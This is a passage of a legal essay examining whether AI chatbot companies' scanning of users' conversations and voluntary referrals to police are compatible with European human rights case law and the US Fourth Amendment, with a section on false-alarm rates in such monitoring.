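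The Post Office's status may have mattered more for metering, because it could choose whether to release the records. Even so, the Court condemned the practice of supplying records when the police asked for them, and under its later reasoning a police request might have been enough to involve the state. *Malone* is harder to apply to a company that checks its own service without any request. The Court accepted that a telephone company could use metering to investigate "possible abuses of the service", but metering did not record the content of calls, so OpenAI could not cite the passage as approval for reading chats.

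Since *Malone*, the Court has held states responsible for private intrusions when officials played a decisive part in them or when the state failed to protect the victim.

### When officials take part

In the summer of 1980, Serge Gehrling went to the Paris police headquarters and told Chief Superintendent Lucien Aimé-Blanc that a cardiologist had hired him to murder a prisoner. He offered to telephone her and get her to talk about the plan. He made the call from Aimé-Blanc's office, and Aimé-Blanc recorded it. The cardiologist, known as Mrs A., later spent eight months in custody. In 1991 a judge dropped the case against her for lack of evidence.

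In *A. v. France* (1993) the Court unanimously rejected the French government's argument that Gehrling had acted on his own account and that lending him a room and some equipment did not make the state responsible. Aimé-Blanc had worked with Gehrling and made a "crucial contribution" in the course of his duties, even though he had hidden the tape from his superiors. The French courts had also held that talk of a murder plot was not part of Mrs A.'s private life. The Court did not need to decide that, because the call was correspondence in any case. The man in Leeds would probably not lose the protection of Article 8 just because he had written about hurting somebody.

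A Dutch case was less clear-cut. In 1993 a prisoner's wife said that her husband's lawyer had made sexual advances to her, but she was reluctant to complain because it would be her word against his. The police connected a tape recorder to her telephone, showed her how to use it, suggested that she steer his calls towards the subject, and collected the tapes. The Dutch courts convicted the lawyer of sexually assaulting her and another woman, and the appeal court did not use the recordings as evidence.

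In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), the government pointed out that the woman had been free to leave the recorder off and could lawfully have recorded the calls without help. The Court held, by six votes to one, that the state was still responsible, because otherwise the authorities could "evade their responsibilities under the Convention by the use of private agents". The dissenting judge, Elisabeth Palm, thought the police had simply told a vulnerable woman how to use a right she already had. She feared the ruling would discourage the police from helping people.

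The Court partly answered her in *Van Vondel v. the Netherlands* (2007). During an official inquiry into irregular drug operations, a former police informer secretly recorded van Vondel, the former officer who had handled him. The informer had asked for the equipment because investigators did not believe his story and he was worried about his safety. At least once, they told him what to get van Vondel to say. The Court accepted that someone in his position may need technical help from the authorities, but held that legal rules must govern that help. There were none, so all seven judges found a breach, including Egbert Myjer, who had criticised *M.M.* in a Dutch human rights journal before he joined the Court.

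The judges also said that people do not necessarily breach Article 8 by recording their own conversations with their own equipment for private use, but they distinguished this from recording "for the benefit of an official inquiry" with the authorities' help.

Parliament passed a statute after the Court's ruling in *Malone*. The Dutch authorities told the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments, that the recordings had been an isolated incident and that they saw no need to change the law.

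### Scanning by choice, under pressure and by order

OpenAI scans chats with its own software, under its own policy and partly to protect its business. No official chose the man in Leeds as a target or supplied the classifier. A court following *Van Vondel* would almost certainly treat this as private conduct. But the Court in that case was describing recordings that people make for private use, and sending a chat to the police is not a private use.

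Official pressure on companies varies in strength. If a detective asked OpenAI to monitor the man's account for a fortnight and report anything he wrote about his former colleague, the state would be responsible for the monitoring, as it was for the recordings in *M.M.* It probably would not be responsible if a minister said in a speech that AI companies should do more.

The Canadian justice minister's threat to regulate OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge falls between the two. Canada is not bound by the Convention, but a British minister could make the same threat. In all three European cases, officials had helped to record a particular person, and a threat to legislate is not obviously a "crucial contribution" of that kind. The state's position would be weaker if the Home Office had privately given companies a list of phrases to look for and met them every month to discuss the results, though users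 would have trouble proving the meetings took place.

If Parliament required OpenAI to scan users' conversations, the company's motives would no longer matter. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Court considered a law that made messaging services such as Telegram store users' messages and help the security services decrypt them. Private companies stored the messages, but the Court held the state responsible because the law required them to do so. A British law that ordered scanning would therefore have to pass the tests in *Malone*. Parliament could probably write clear enough rules. It would be harder to show that checking everybody's conversations was necessary in a democratic society, a question the Court never reached in *Malone*.

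### The duty to protect people from one another

The Convention can also require a state to protect people's rights against private parties, even when officials have taken no part in an intrusion. Lawyers call this a positive obligation. The judges in *A. v. France* hinted at it when they added that Mrs A. was entitled to the protection of French law "in any event".

The leading case on monitoring by a private company is about a Romanian employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu. His employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his fiancée and his brother, some of them intimate. It dismissed him for personal use of its resources, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

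In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (September 2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a private employer's monitoring of an employee's messages was not interference by a state authority. But it held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the employee. They had not established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read his messages, what specific reason it had for doing so, or whether it could have achieved its aim without reading them. The court said that an employer could restrict private life at work but could not reduce it "to zero".

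The judges listed what national authorities should consider when an employer monitors communications:

1. whether it told the employee clearly and in advance;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content, whether it covered all messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it read content;
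4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what the consequences were for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose;
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, above all to stop the employer reading content without prior notice.

The employee must also be able to go to a court that can examine how the employer met these criteria.

OpenAI publicly acknowledges its monitoring and has serious reasons for it. It could add that software checks the chats so that staff read only a few. However, it examines the content of everyone's conversations indefinitely, and a referral may lead the police to visit a user's home. An appeal to OpenAI against a ban would not count as access to a court, though a user could sue under data protection law.

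Judges might give a chatbot user less protection than an employee. Bărbulescu depended on his employer for his living, but the man in Leeds could close his account at any time. Bărbulescu's employer had also read messages meant for other people, while OpenAI can argue that the man's messages were addressed to it. On the other hand, Bărbulescu's employer had banned personal use of its computers, and ChatGPT allows personal conversations of almost any kind.

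### When a state protects privacy too much

In March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It described him, linked to his picture and said that he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy of his own age or older. The boy found out when a man emailed him offering to meet. His father went to the police, but the internet provider refused to say who had placed the advertisement, because the law protected the confidentiality of telecommunications. The Finnish courts could not order it to do so, because Parliament had allowed the police to obtain such data only for certain offences, and the offence here, malicious misrepresentation, was not one of them.

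The European Court found unanimously in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) that Finland had failed to protect the boy. It said that internet users must have a guarantee of privacy, but that this guarantee "cannot be absolute" and must sometimes give way to the prevention of crime or the rights of others. Finland argued that the boy could have claimed damages from the provider, but the Court thought this inadequate because he needed a way to identify the culprit and bring him to justice. Finland had changed its law in 2004, too late to help him.

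If Parliament allowed AI companies to disclose chats only under a warrant, with no exception for emergencies, and somebody died while the police were waiting for one, the victim's family could cite *K.U.* to argue that Britain had repeated Finland's mistake. But *K.U.* does not mean that companies must search for crimes. The Finnish police already knew about the offence and wanted to identify one person. The Court also said that a positive obligation must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities or the legislature.

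### Why the state needs rules, but not particular ones

Positive obligations generally require law, because Article 8 gives the man in Leeds no claim against OpenAI itself. His right to privacy has no practical effect on the company unless British law gives him such a claim. Someone also has to decide between the user who wants confidentiality, the person he may be threatening and the company, which has an interest in the outcome because it wants to avoid blame. In *K.U.* the Court said that reconciling such competing interests is the legislature's task.

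The Court leaves the form of that framework largely to each state, because legal systems differ and governments have not agreed on one approach. Of 34 European states surveyed for *Bărbulescu*, only six had legislated explicitly on privacy at work. The Court therefore gave states wide discretion, which it calls a "margin of appreciation", to decide whether workplace monitoring needed its own legislation. For grave acts, such as sexual abuse, the Court requires effective criminal law. For less serious ones, employment law, data protection law or a claim for damages may be enough. The Court did not suggest in either *Bărbulescu* or *K.U.* that a private company needs a warrant to monitor its own service.

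### The American private-search doctrine

American constitutional law has no real equivalent of these positive obligations. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts only the government and its agents. If a private company searches a customer's property on its own initiative, the police may repeat the search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. The Supreme Court set out the modern version of this private-search doctrine in 1984, the year of *Malone*, in a case where a courier company's staff had found cocaine in a damaged parcel.

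Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, explained in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that the doctrine is harder to apply when software does the company's searching. An AOL filter had identified one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email as child abuse material. AOL stopped the email, closed his account and reported him to NCMEC. No AOL employee had looked at the files, according to Courthouse News, but NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant.

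The Tenth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court for Kansas, Colorado and four other states, held that the Fourth Amendment bound the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, as part of the government or its agent. Congress had funded NCMEC and given it special law enforcement duties and powers. The court also held that NCMEC had gone further than repeating AOL's search, since AOL's filter had flagged only one image.

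Gorsuch added that opening the email resembled a trespass on Ackerman's papers. *Tenth Circuit*, a commentary published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls this part of the opinion "somewhat puzzling". Gorsuch's reasoning is nearly the reverse of that of Megarry, who held in 1979 that tapping was lawful partly because nobody had trespassed.

When Ackerman's case returned to the Tenth Circuit (2020), the judges still let prosecutors use the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

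In *United States v. Wilson*, in 2021, the federal appeals court for the western states reached a similar result about the police. Google's software had matched four images in Luke Wilson's email account with known abuse material. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the images before they were passed to the police in San Diego, where an officer viewed them without a warrant. The court held that he needed one, because he learned exactly what the images showed, whereas Google's report had given only a general category. A California state court had upheld the same search the year before. Two other federal appeals courts had also allowed the police to open matched files, reasoning that a match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains. A classifier cannot identify a threatening conversation with that certainty.

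No American appeals court appears to have applied these rulings to chatbot conversations yet. Suppose a man in Denver had written the messages that the man in Leeds wrote. If OpenAI's reviewers read twelve of them and sent those twelve to the police, the police could probably read them without a warrant. If the company also sent a year of chats that nobody had opened, the police would probably need a warrant to read those. So the more of a user's conversations a company's staff read, the more the police can read without a warrant. This is awkward because human review also protects users from mistaken reports.

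The man in Denver might get no protection. American police do not need a warrant to read a letter that its recipient has handed to them, and OpenAI would say it was the recipient of his messages.

### Ordering a company to search

American courts can treat a private company as the government's agent if officials push it into searching. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that private railway companies acted for the government when they tested staff for alcohol and drugs under federal safety rules. This included tests that the rules made optional, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to see the results.

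If Congress ordered AI companies to scan conversations, the case would be even clearer, and defendants could ask the courts to exclude what the companies found. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests without warrants because their purpose was safety rather than prosecution. But in 2001 it refused to extend that exception to a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and reported them to the police. A law that made companies look for evidence of crime would probably fail for the same reason.

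Congress therefore has good reason to leave scanning voluntary. Companies must report child abuse material but need not search for it, and prosecutors rely on this when a defendant says that a company was working for the government. Prosecutors won with this argument in a 2022 appeal about Yahoo. The judges found that the company had its own reasons for keeping abusers off its service, even though it had been in contact with the FBI.

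Europe has much the same paradox. A user has more protection under Article 8 against scanning that Parliament orders than against identical scanning that a company chooses to do. A government that wants the information without the legal burden is better off saying nothing in public and hoping companies scan anyway. The consequences of ordering a search are milder in Europe, because a breach of Article 8 does not automatically keep evidence out of court, and a state can pass a law to supply a missing legal basis.

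Parliament could avoid the problem by limiting what companies do instead of ordering them to search. Rules on who may read a flagged chat, or when a company must tell the user about a referral, would not turn OpenAI into an agent of the police. A warrant requirement is more likely to do so, because if a judge had to authorise each human review, the state would be approving the reading of a particular person's conversation. OpenAI's reviewer would then be in much the same position as the Post Office staff who recorded calls under the Home Secretary's warrant.

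### The case for contract and data protection law

Some people think that a company policing its own product is a matter for contract and data protection law. The man in Leeds agreed to OpenAI's terms and sent his messages to OpenAI's system. Nobody needs a warrant to read messages addressed to them, or to stop customers using their product to hurt someone. Unlike Malone, who had no choice of telephone company, he can use another chatbot if he dislikes the monitoring, or run an open model on his own computer, where no company will see what he types.

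The dissent in *Bărbulescu* provides legal support for this view. Its six judges included the Court's president, Guido Raimondi, and its British judge, Tim Eicke. They agreed that Romania had to protect employees' privacy, but thought a state could do this by providing adequate civil remedies. They thought the majority had looked too narrowly at how the employment courts handled one dismissal. Bărbulescu could have complained to the regulator or sought compensation in court under Romania's data protection law, or brought an ordinary claim for damages. He did none of these, and he did not challenge the prosecutor's decision to reject his criminal complaint.

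Britain offers comparable remedies. The man could complain to the data protection regulator or sue OpenAI for compensation. Megarry found no right of privacy in English law in 1979, but since 2004 the courts have recognised a claim for misuse of private information. Because the European Court leaves states so much choice, these remedies are a convincing answer to the claim that Article 8 already requires a warrant for scanning or human review.

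The argument is weaker for voluntary referrals. The man cannot sue over a report to the police that he never hears about, and he cannot choose a more discreet company if no company publishes its criteria for referrals. He also did not negotiate the terms he accepted, and OpenAI can rewrite them.

British data protection law may also fall short of what *Bărbulescu* requires. The majority found against Romania because its courts had not properly weighed the employee's privacy against the company's reasons for monitoring him. Since the 2025 reform, a company that uses personal data to detect or report crime no longer has to weigh the user's interests, as long as the use is necessary. A British court could still weigh them when deciding what "necessary" means, because the Human Rights Act requires judges to read legislation compatibly with the Convention where they can. If the court did not,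 the man could complain to Strasbourg that Britain had failed to protect him from OpenAI.

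## Does Malone's ruling on telephone records cover reports that a company volunteers?

When OpenAI reports a user to the police, it acts much as the Post Office did when it voluntarily supplied metering records. In six paragraphs of *Malone*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Post Office's practice breached Article 8 because no legal rules governed it. This part of the judgment is the most likely to help the man in Leeds object to a referral.

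### How close is the comparison?

The Post Office metered calls for its own purposes, such as billing, but sometimes metered a line for the police. Similarly, OpenAI stores chats so that users can return to them and checks them to enforce its own policies, but its reviewers study a dangerous user partly to decide whether to call the police.

Metering also used only signals that customers had sent to the Post Office, yet the European Court of Human Rights treated the release of the records to the police as an interference. OpenAI's best answer to the offence of interception is that the man was writing to the company. That does not help it much here, because the Post Office was also entitled to the information it held, and the interference was in passing that information to the police.

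Nor did anyone compel either of them. The Post Office supplied the records without a subpoena, and OpenAI makes its referrals without any order.

The Post Office's conditions for releasing the records were public, but nobody could enforce them. The Home Office's 1977 circular was looser than the "serious crime" condition that ministers announced to Parliament. It allowed local Post Office managers to give the police certain kinds of help without asking headquarters whenever the police could arrest the suspect without a warrant, as they then could for ordinary theft. The circular was about Post Office help in general and may not have governed metering, but a customer who relied on the statement to Parliament could not have known what instructions the managers had. OpenAI's users similarly can read its general test but not the criteria its staff apply.

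### A phone bill and a conversation

In February 1995 the police learned that two men were planning to rob a Securicor cash van. The police hid a microphone in a sofa in one man's flat. They also asked British Telecom for an itemised bill for the flat's telephone, hoping to identify a third man. British Telecom required a superintendent to countersign the request and then supplied the bill. Prosecutors later used it to confirm the times of the secret recordings.

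The suspects complained that the law merely protected British Telecom's staff from prosecution for disclosing such information, and did not limit how the police could use the bill or set a time for destroying it. That was true of the 1985 rules, but in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that the safeguards the law must contain depend on the "nature and extent of the interference". The bill listed numbers called between two dates, without showing what anyone had said or who had made the calls. Because the information was so limited, a statutory permission to disclose it for the prevention of crime was enough.

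This makes the metering ruling narrower than it looks. Parliament had to pass some law on disclosing telephone records, where previously nothing had prohibited it, but a fairly loose law was good enough. The law did not have to require a warrant, or even set rules on storing the records. British data protection law now contains a similar permission to disclose, so a company might argue that Parliament has already cured the fault the Court found in *Malone*.

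The argument works for a list of login times, but much less well for chats. In the same judgment the Court found a breach over the microphone in the sofa, because only Home Office guidelines governed its use, and they were neither binding nor directly available to the public. It added that the police need "specific statutory or other express legal authority" for more invasive measures. A year of someone's conversations with a chatbot records what they said, at length and under their own account, so by the Court's reasoning it is much closer to the microphone than to the phone bill.

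### Benedik and the internet provider

In 2006 police in the Swiss canton of Valais monitored a file-sharing network on which people exchanged images of child abuse. They recorded users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and passed one to the police in Slovenia. The address was dynamic, meaning that the internet provider assigned a new one each time a customer connected, so only the provider could tell who had been using it. The Slovenian police asked the provider without a court order, and it gave them the name and address of a subscriber, whose son, Igor Benedik, turned out to be the user.

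Slovenia's Constitutional Court held, by seven votes to two, that Benedik had given up his privacy by sharing files openly on a public network. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because he had shown strangers the files without telling them who he was. The police wanted the subscriber's name and address only to identify the person behind online activity they had already seen, so the Court treated this seemingly "peripheral information" as inseparable from that activity.

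The judges found that the police had needed a court order. They also criticised the apparent lack of rules on how long the police could keep the information the provider gave them, of safeguards against abuse by officials, and of independent supervision. They held that Slovenia had breached Article 8. It was hard to argue that the police could not have waited for a court order, because they obtained one for much the same information four months after first getting it and had apparently done nothing with the case in between.

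*Benedik* extends the metering ruling to the internet in a way that helps the man in Leeds. The Slovenian police had the content and needed a name, whereas OpenAI can supply both when it refers a user. The Court also judged the law partly by what the police could lawfully do with the information afterwards, which it had not done for metering in 1984.

But *Benedik* does not set a general rule that companies may give users' details to the police only under a court order. The provider was not volunteering anything, because Slovenian law obliged it to answer. In concluding that the police needed an order, the Court relied heavily on Slovenia's constitution, which required one for any interference with the privacy of communications. Britain has no such constitutional rule. Benedik had also stayed anonymous on the network, while the man in Leeds has an account with OpenAI. And neither side had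 shown the judges the provider's contract, so they did not have to decide how much its terms mattered, whereas OpenAI would certainly produce its own contract.

### Who made the first move

Courts do not always accept that a company's help is voluntary. In 2011 prosecutors in Bochum, Germany, were investigating a client of Ulrich Sommer, a criminal defence lawyer. They asked Sommer's bank for more than two years of his transactions and asked it not to tell him. They did not order the bank to comply, but they mentioned what could happen to witnesses who refused. They put 53 of the transactions in the case file, where the other suspects' lawyers could read the names of Sommer's clients. Sommer found out some ten months later, when he was allowed to see the file.

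In *Sommer v. Germany* (2017), the government argued, as a German court had held, that the bank had acted voluntarily. The European Court of Human Rights still found a breach of Article 8, which the Council of Europe attributes to procedural shortcomings in the inspection of the account. The case is an imperfect guide to private companies because the chief prosecutor regarded the bank as a public body. But it suggests that a government cannot expect to win by arguing that the bank acted voluntarily.

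However, an official had asked for the information in all of these cases, including *Malone*. The metering ruling therefore closely fits emergency requests from public authorities to Google or OpenAI. When OpenAI rings the police unprompted about the man in Leeds, no public authority has yet acted. He would have to argue that Britain had failed to protect him from the company. The Court found such a failure in *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), where the Ukrainian courts had not protected an employee whose employer had processed data from his work phone.

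The former colleague's safety also matters. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. That duty falls on the police rather than on OpenAI, but it means the Court is very unlikely to criticise a company for warning them of a planned murder. Malone was suspected of handling stolen antiques, and no life was at risk if the Post Office refused to help the police.

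A legislature can address the danger by writing an emergency exception into the law, so the danger is a poor reason for having no rules. In a Spanish case in 2017, the Court accepted that the word "urgency" was clear enough for people to know when the police could act without a judge, although nobody can list every emergency in advance.

### The landlord who rings the police

Suppose that the man's landlord comes to mend the boiler, sees a map of the colleague's street and a note of when she leaves for work on the kitchen table, and rings the police. No warrant or statute authorises the call, and he has published no criteria for making it. Most people would think badly of him if he kept quiet. A neighbour who heard threats through the wall could also ring the police, as could a bank clerk whose customer explained what a withdrawal was for. All three learned something lawfully and decided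 for themselves to report it.

It is hard to see why OpenAI should have less freedom than the landlord. The man told the company about his plans himself, whereas the landlord had only come about the boiler. If the law made OpenAI wait for a judge, it would give a would-be killer a protection he has nowhere else, and his victim would suffer for it. It would also be absurd for the police to have to ignore a warning because it came from a company.

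Some American law supports a further version of this objection, that people who give information to a company accept the risk that it will tell the police. A concurring opinion in *Benedik* cites *Smith v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that callers could not reasonably expect privacy in the numbers they dialled, which the telephone company obviously knew. But according to the same opinion, American law did recognise a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of calls, and a chat consists entirely of content.

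The Spanish case involved this kind of tip-off. In December 2007 Carlos Trabajo Rueda left his computer at a shop in Seville for repair. The technician opened some files to test his work, found images of child abuse, and took the computer to the police. They looked in the folder he had told them about, but they also searched the download folder of a file-sharing program and gave the machine to their computer specialists for a fuller examination. They told the investigating judge only after taking these steps.

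In *Trabajo Rueda c. Espagne* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that the police had breached Article 8. They had gone well beyond checking the technician's story, and without the judicial authorisation that Spanish law normally required. They could have obtained it fairly quickly, and the files were not going to disappear, because they had the computer in custody and disconnected from the internet. The court did not criticise the technician for reporting what he had seen.

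The dissenting judge, Dmitry Dedov, thought this much too fussy, because a member of the public had discovered a crime and the police had confirmed it. He also feared that the ruling would conflict with the state's policy on people who report wrongdoing. But the majority's ruling left the technician free to report whatever he liked and affected only what the police could do next.

So the objection is right about the call to the police itself, but *Trabajo Rueda* suggests that it is much weaker once the police have the information. The police may surely read the threats that OpenAI sends them, but they are not obviously entitled to read a year of other chats just because OpenAI chose to send those too.

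### What makes OpenAI different from a landlord

OpenAI does watch people on a scale no landlord could manage, as critics usually reply. This increases the number of mistakes and the number of people who have to think about what they type, but it does not make it wrong to report any particular threat. A supermarket chain has thousands of cameras and reports shoplifters every day, and few people would make it apply for a warrant.

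Secrecy is not decisive either. OpenAI does not promise to tell the man that it has reported him, but neither does the neighbour, who may well ask the police not to reveal her name.

It matters more that the company searches systematically. The landlord saw the map by chance, and nobody could have written a rule in advance for what he should do. OpenAI's monitoring is a settled practice, like the one the Court examined in *Malone*, and Parliament could regulate it. The bank clerk is a bad example for the other side, because banks watch all their customers' accounts and Parliament has told them when they must report suspected money laundering and to whom.

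Handing over a transcript also differs from describing a conversation. In *Spencer*, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted at length in *Benedik*, the Supreme Court of Canada contrasted a person who repeats a suspect's words to the police with police who obtain a recording of them, and regarded the recording as the greater danger. The landlord can tell the police only what he remembers, while OpenAI can give them the man's exact words, the date and time of each message, and everything else he typed that month. However, the Canadian judges were worried about the state procuring recordings, and the police have not procured this transcript.

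These differences justify a statute on how companies report their users, but they do not show that a company should need a warrant before it warns the police that someone may be about to die. The statute could specify how serious a threat must be, how much of a conversation the company may send, and when it must tell the user.

### Are the rules clear enough on what a company may send?

Malone had no data protection law to rely on. Parliament passed the first Data Protection Act only three weeks before the Court gave its judgment. Today's disclosure rules, which a regulator can enforce, are a real improvement on having none.

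The rules are clearest for communications data, the successor to metering records. The government's *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) tells public authorities that they should ordinarily have an authorisation that compels the company to disclose. But companies can still disclose such data voluntarily, because section 12 of the 2016 Act repealed certain powers to get it "without the consent of the operator" and left disclosure with consent in place. Under the code, an officer who asks a company for data has lawful authority to receive it if the company provides it voluntarily and complies with data protection law. A detective who asked OpenAI when the man had logged in would therefore probably commit no offence if the company lawfully chose to tell him.

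The voluntary route resembles the metering practice in *Malone*, except that officers who lack lawful authority now commit a criminal offence. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is also likely to ask why an officer deliberately avoided the authorisation procedure. After *P.G. and J.H.*, the law is probably clear enough for login times and account details. It is still odd that an officer can get by consent what Parliament otherwise makes him obtain through an independent official. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Britain lost on an earlier system of access to operators' data because it was not limited to serious crime and did not require prior independent review. The voluntary route also lacks both safeguards, but that ruling depended on what domestic law then required, so it does not automatically make the present arrangement unlawful.

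The chats themselves are less protected, because the code and the offence cover communications data, not content. If OpenAI is the recipient of the man's messages, disclosing them is not interception, and an officer who informally asks for the messages may face fewer specific restrictions than one who asks when the man sent them. The remaining rules are the general ones in data protection law, which let a company disclose what is necessary to detect or prevent any crime, however minor. A court that followed *Malone* and *P.G. and J.H.* would probably find these rules too vague to support police requests for the content of private conversations, at least outside emergencies.

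The rules are just as vague when OpenAI volunteers the chats, but the *Malone* test does not apply directly, because the discretion belongs to a company. The law would let OpenAI report a user for planning to steal a bicycle. Only OpenAI's own policy suggests that it wouldn't, and OpenAI can rewrite that policy. Discretion this wide would almost certainly breach Article 8 if a public authority held it. The fact that a private company holds it is a good reason to legislate, and perhaps an argument that Britain has failed in its positive obligation, but the Court has not yet extended that obligation to cases like this.

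### Are they clear enough on what the police may do?

West Yorkshire Police are a public authority, so Article 8 applies to them once they open OpenAI's report, even though a private company sent it. They need no special power to receive the report because the common law lets them gather information about crime. They also have a duty to protect life, so it would be strange if they needed permission to read a warning.

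The law on keeping the report is a little more difficult. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the police may hold only personal data that is relevant and not excessive, must not keep it for longer than they need it, and must review it periodically. These rules are binding and public, but they leave a lot to the police, who decide what they need. In 2019 the European Court ruled in favour of John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal record. The police had recorded his attendance at demonstrations in a database on extremism. The court was concerned that the database's legal basis was vague, and found a breach partly because there was no fixed limit on how long the police could keep the entries.

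The English courts have also held that data protection law does not always set clear enough limits on the police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had to obey the Data Protection Act and a code of practice, and it had its own written policies. The judges still found that the law gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

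Passing the chats to another agency is less of a problem in itself. In *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Dutch investigators to give lawfully obtained data to the competition authority, which used it in a price-fixing case. But those transfers had a legal basis, and Dutch law had sufficient procedural safeguards.

British law is weakest in limiting how much the police may read. Suppose OpenAI sends West Yorkshire Police the man's whole chat history because that is easier than picking out the relevant part. Officers visit him and find that he is writing a novel. No statute requires them to ask a judge before they read the remaining eleven months of messages, which may deal with his debts, his drinking or someone else's crimes. They need only decide that reading on is necessary for police work. By contrast, since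 2022, when a victim or witness volunteers a phone, the police may extract information from it only under statutory conditions, which include the person's agreement. The man in Leeds has not agreed to anything, and no similar provision covers conversations that a company hands over.

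## How often is the monitoring wrong, and does it change what people say?

If the man in Leeds is only writing a novel, OpenAI has sent the police a false alarm. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. False alarms could be common even with good software and careful reviewers, because very few of the people who talk to a chatbot about violence go on to commit it.

### Why an accurate filter raises so many false alarms

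In this hypothetical example, a company scans 100 million conversations, of which 10 precede real violence. Its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 9 of the true ones.

| | Precede violence | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged by the filter | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Referred to the police | 9 | about 1,000 |

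About one flag in 10,000 is correct, because the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand and there are ten million harmless conversations for every dangerous one. After review, about one referral in 112 is correct.

Catching all 10 dangerous conversations would hardly change this. Making fewer mistakes about the harmless ones would help much more. If the reviewers dismissed 99.9% of the false flags, about one referral in 12 would be real. The result would be the same if the reviewers were no better but violence were ten times as common. Any estimate therefore depends on how rare violence is among chatbot users, which nobody knows with much precision.

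The example also counts a referral as false whenever violence would not have followed, which is a harsh test. A man who plans to kill his ex-girlfriend and then loses his nerve may well have needed a visit. The police might gladly make 112 visits to prevent one murder. The other 111 people might not much mind a ten-minute talk with an officer on the doorstep, but they would mind armed officers breaking down the door.

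### Published error rates

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In January 2025 its researchers reported that these classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. In January 2026 they described a newer version that refused 0.05%. The invented rate of 0.1% is therefore realistic for a good filter, though threats are harder to identify, because many people say they could kill their boss without meaning it, while few innocently ask how to make a nerve agent.

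The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error rates and directs readers to separate data files. Those files cover moderation in general, so any error rate in them would not show how often the company mistakenly reported someone to the police.

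In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Three of the researchers independently judged what each company disclosed about voluntary referrals. They found that no company disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Only OpenAI stated that people, rather than software, make the decision. They also cite a 2026 article by Theodore Christakis, who found that the companies largely did not disclose their criteria, number of referrals or error rates. The study covers only what companies publish, so their reviewers may be better or worse than the lack of disclosure suggests.

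Schools provide a rough comparison, because some have checked the alerts they receive. Many American schools use software from Gaggle to scan pupils' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials decided that almost two thirds were nothing to worry about, including more than 200 from homework.

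That is far better than one in 112, but the officials were judging whether an alert deserved attention, not whether an attack would have followed. Many more teenagers are unhappy than would commit murder.

### Reports of child abuse

The police have far more experience with companies' reports of child sexual abuse. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered 52% of them relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 852 of them, or 20%, contained child abuse material, and 471 were false alarms.

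The two forces counted different things, and a report can be useless even when the software was right, for example if it lacks the details needed to find the suspect. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shelby Grossman and others, which documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police in the American reporting system. Still, these rates are probably better than anyone could achieve for threats of violence, because images of abuse are much more common than planned murders and hash matching works on many of those images.

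One famous mistake began in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained warrants for his data, found that he had committed no crime and closed the case. He learned of the investigation from a letter that December. When the New York Times reported his story in August 2022, Google had not restored the account and stood by its decision.

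Companies' reports of child abuse also do a great deal of good. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that police arrest about 800 suspects and safeguard about 1,200 children a month, and it attributes much of this to companies' reports. Most of those reports come from social networks and messaging services rather than chatbots. Many are unusable, but that would be a weak reason for companies to stop making them.

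### Reports of planned violence

OpenAI's regular transparency figures leave out the people it refers to the police for planning violence. On 30 October 2026, however, the company announced that it had made more than 200 such referrals between July and September. It did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or name the countries involved, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also did not disclose how many conversations it had scanned to find these cases, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many turned out to be mistaken.

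For a service as large as ChatGPT, 200 is a small number, which suggests that OpenAI's reviewers dismiss nearly everything the software flags. We can't tell from this number whether they dismiss the right cases.

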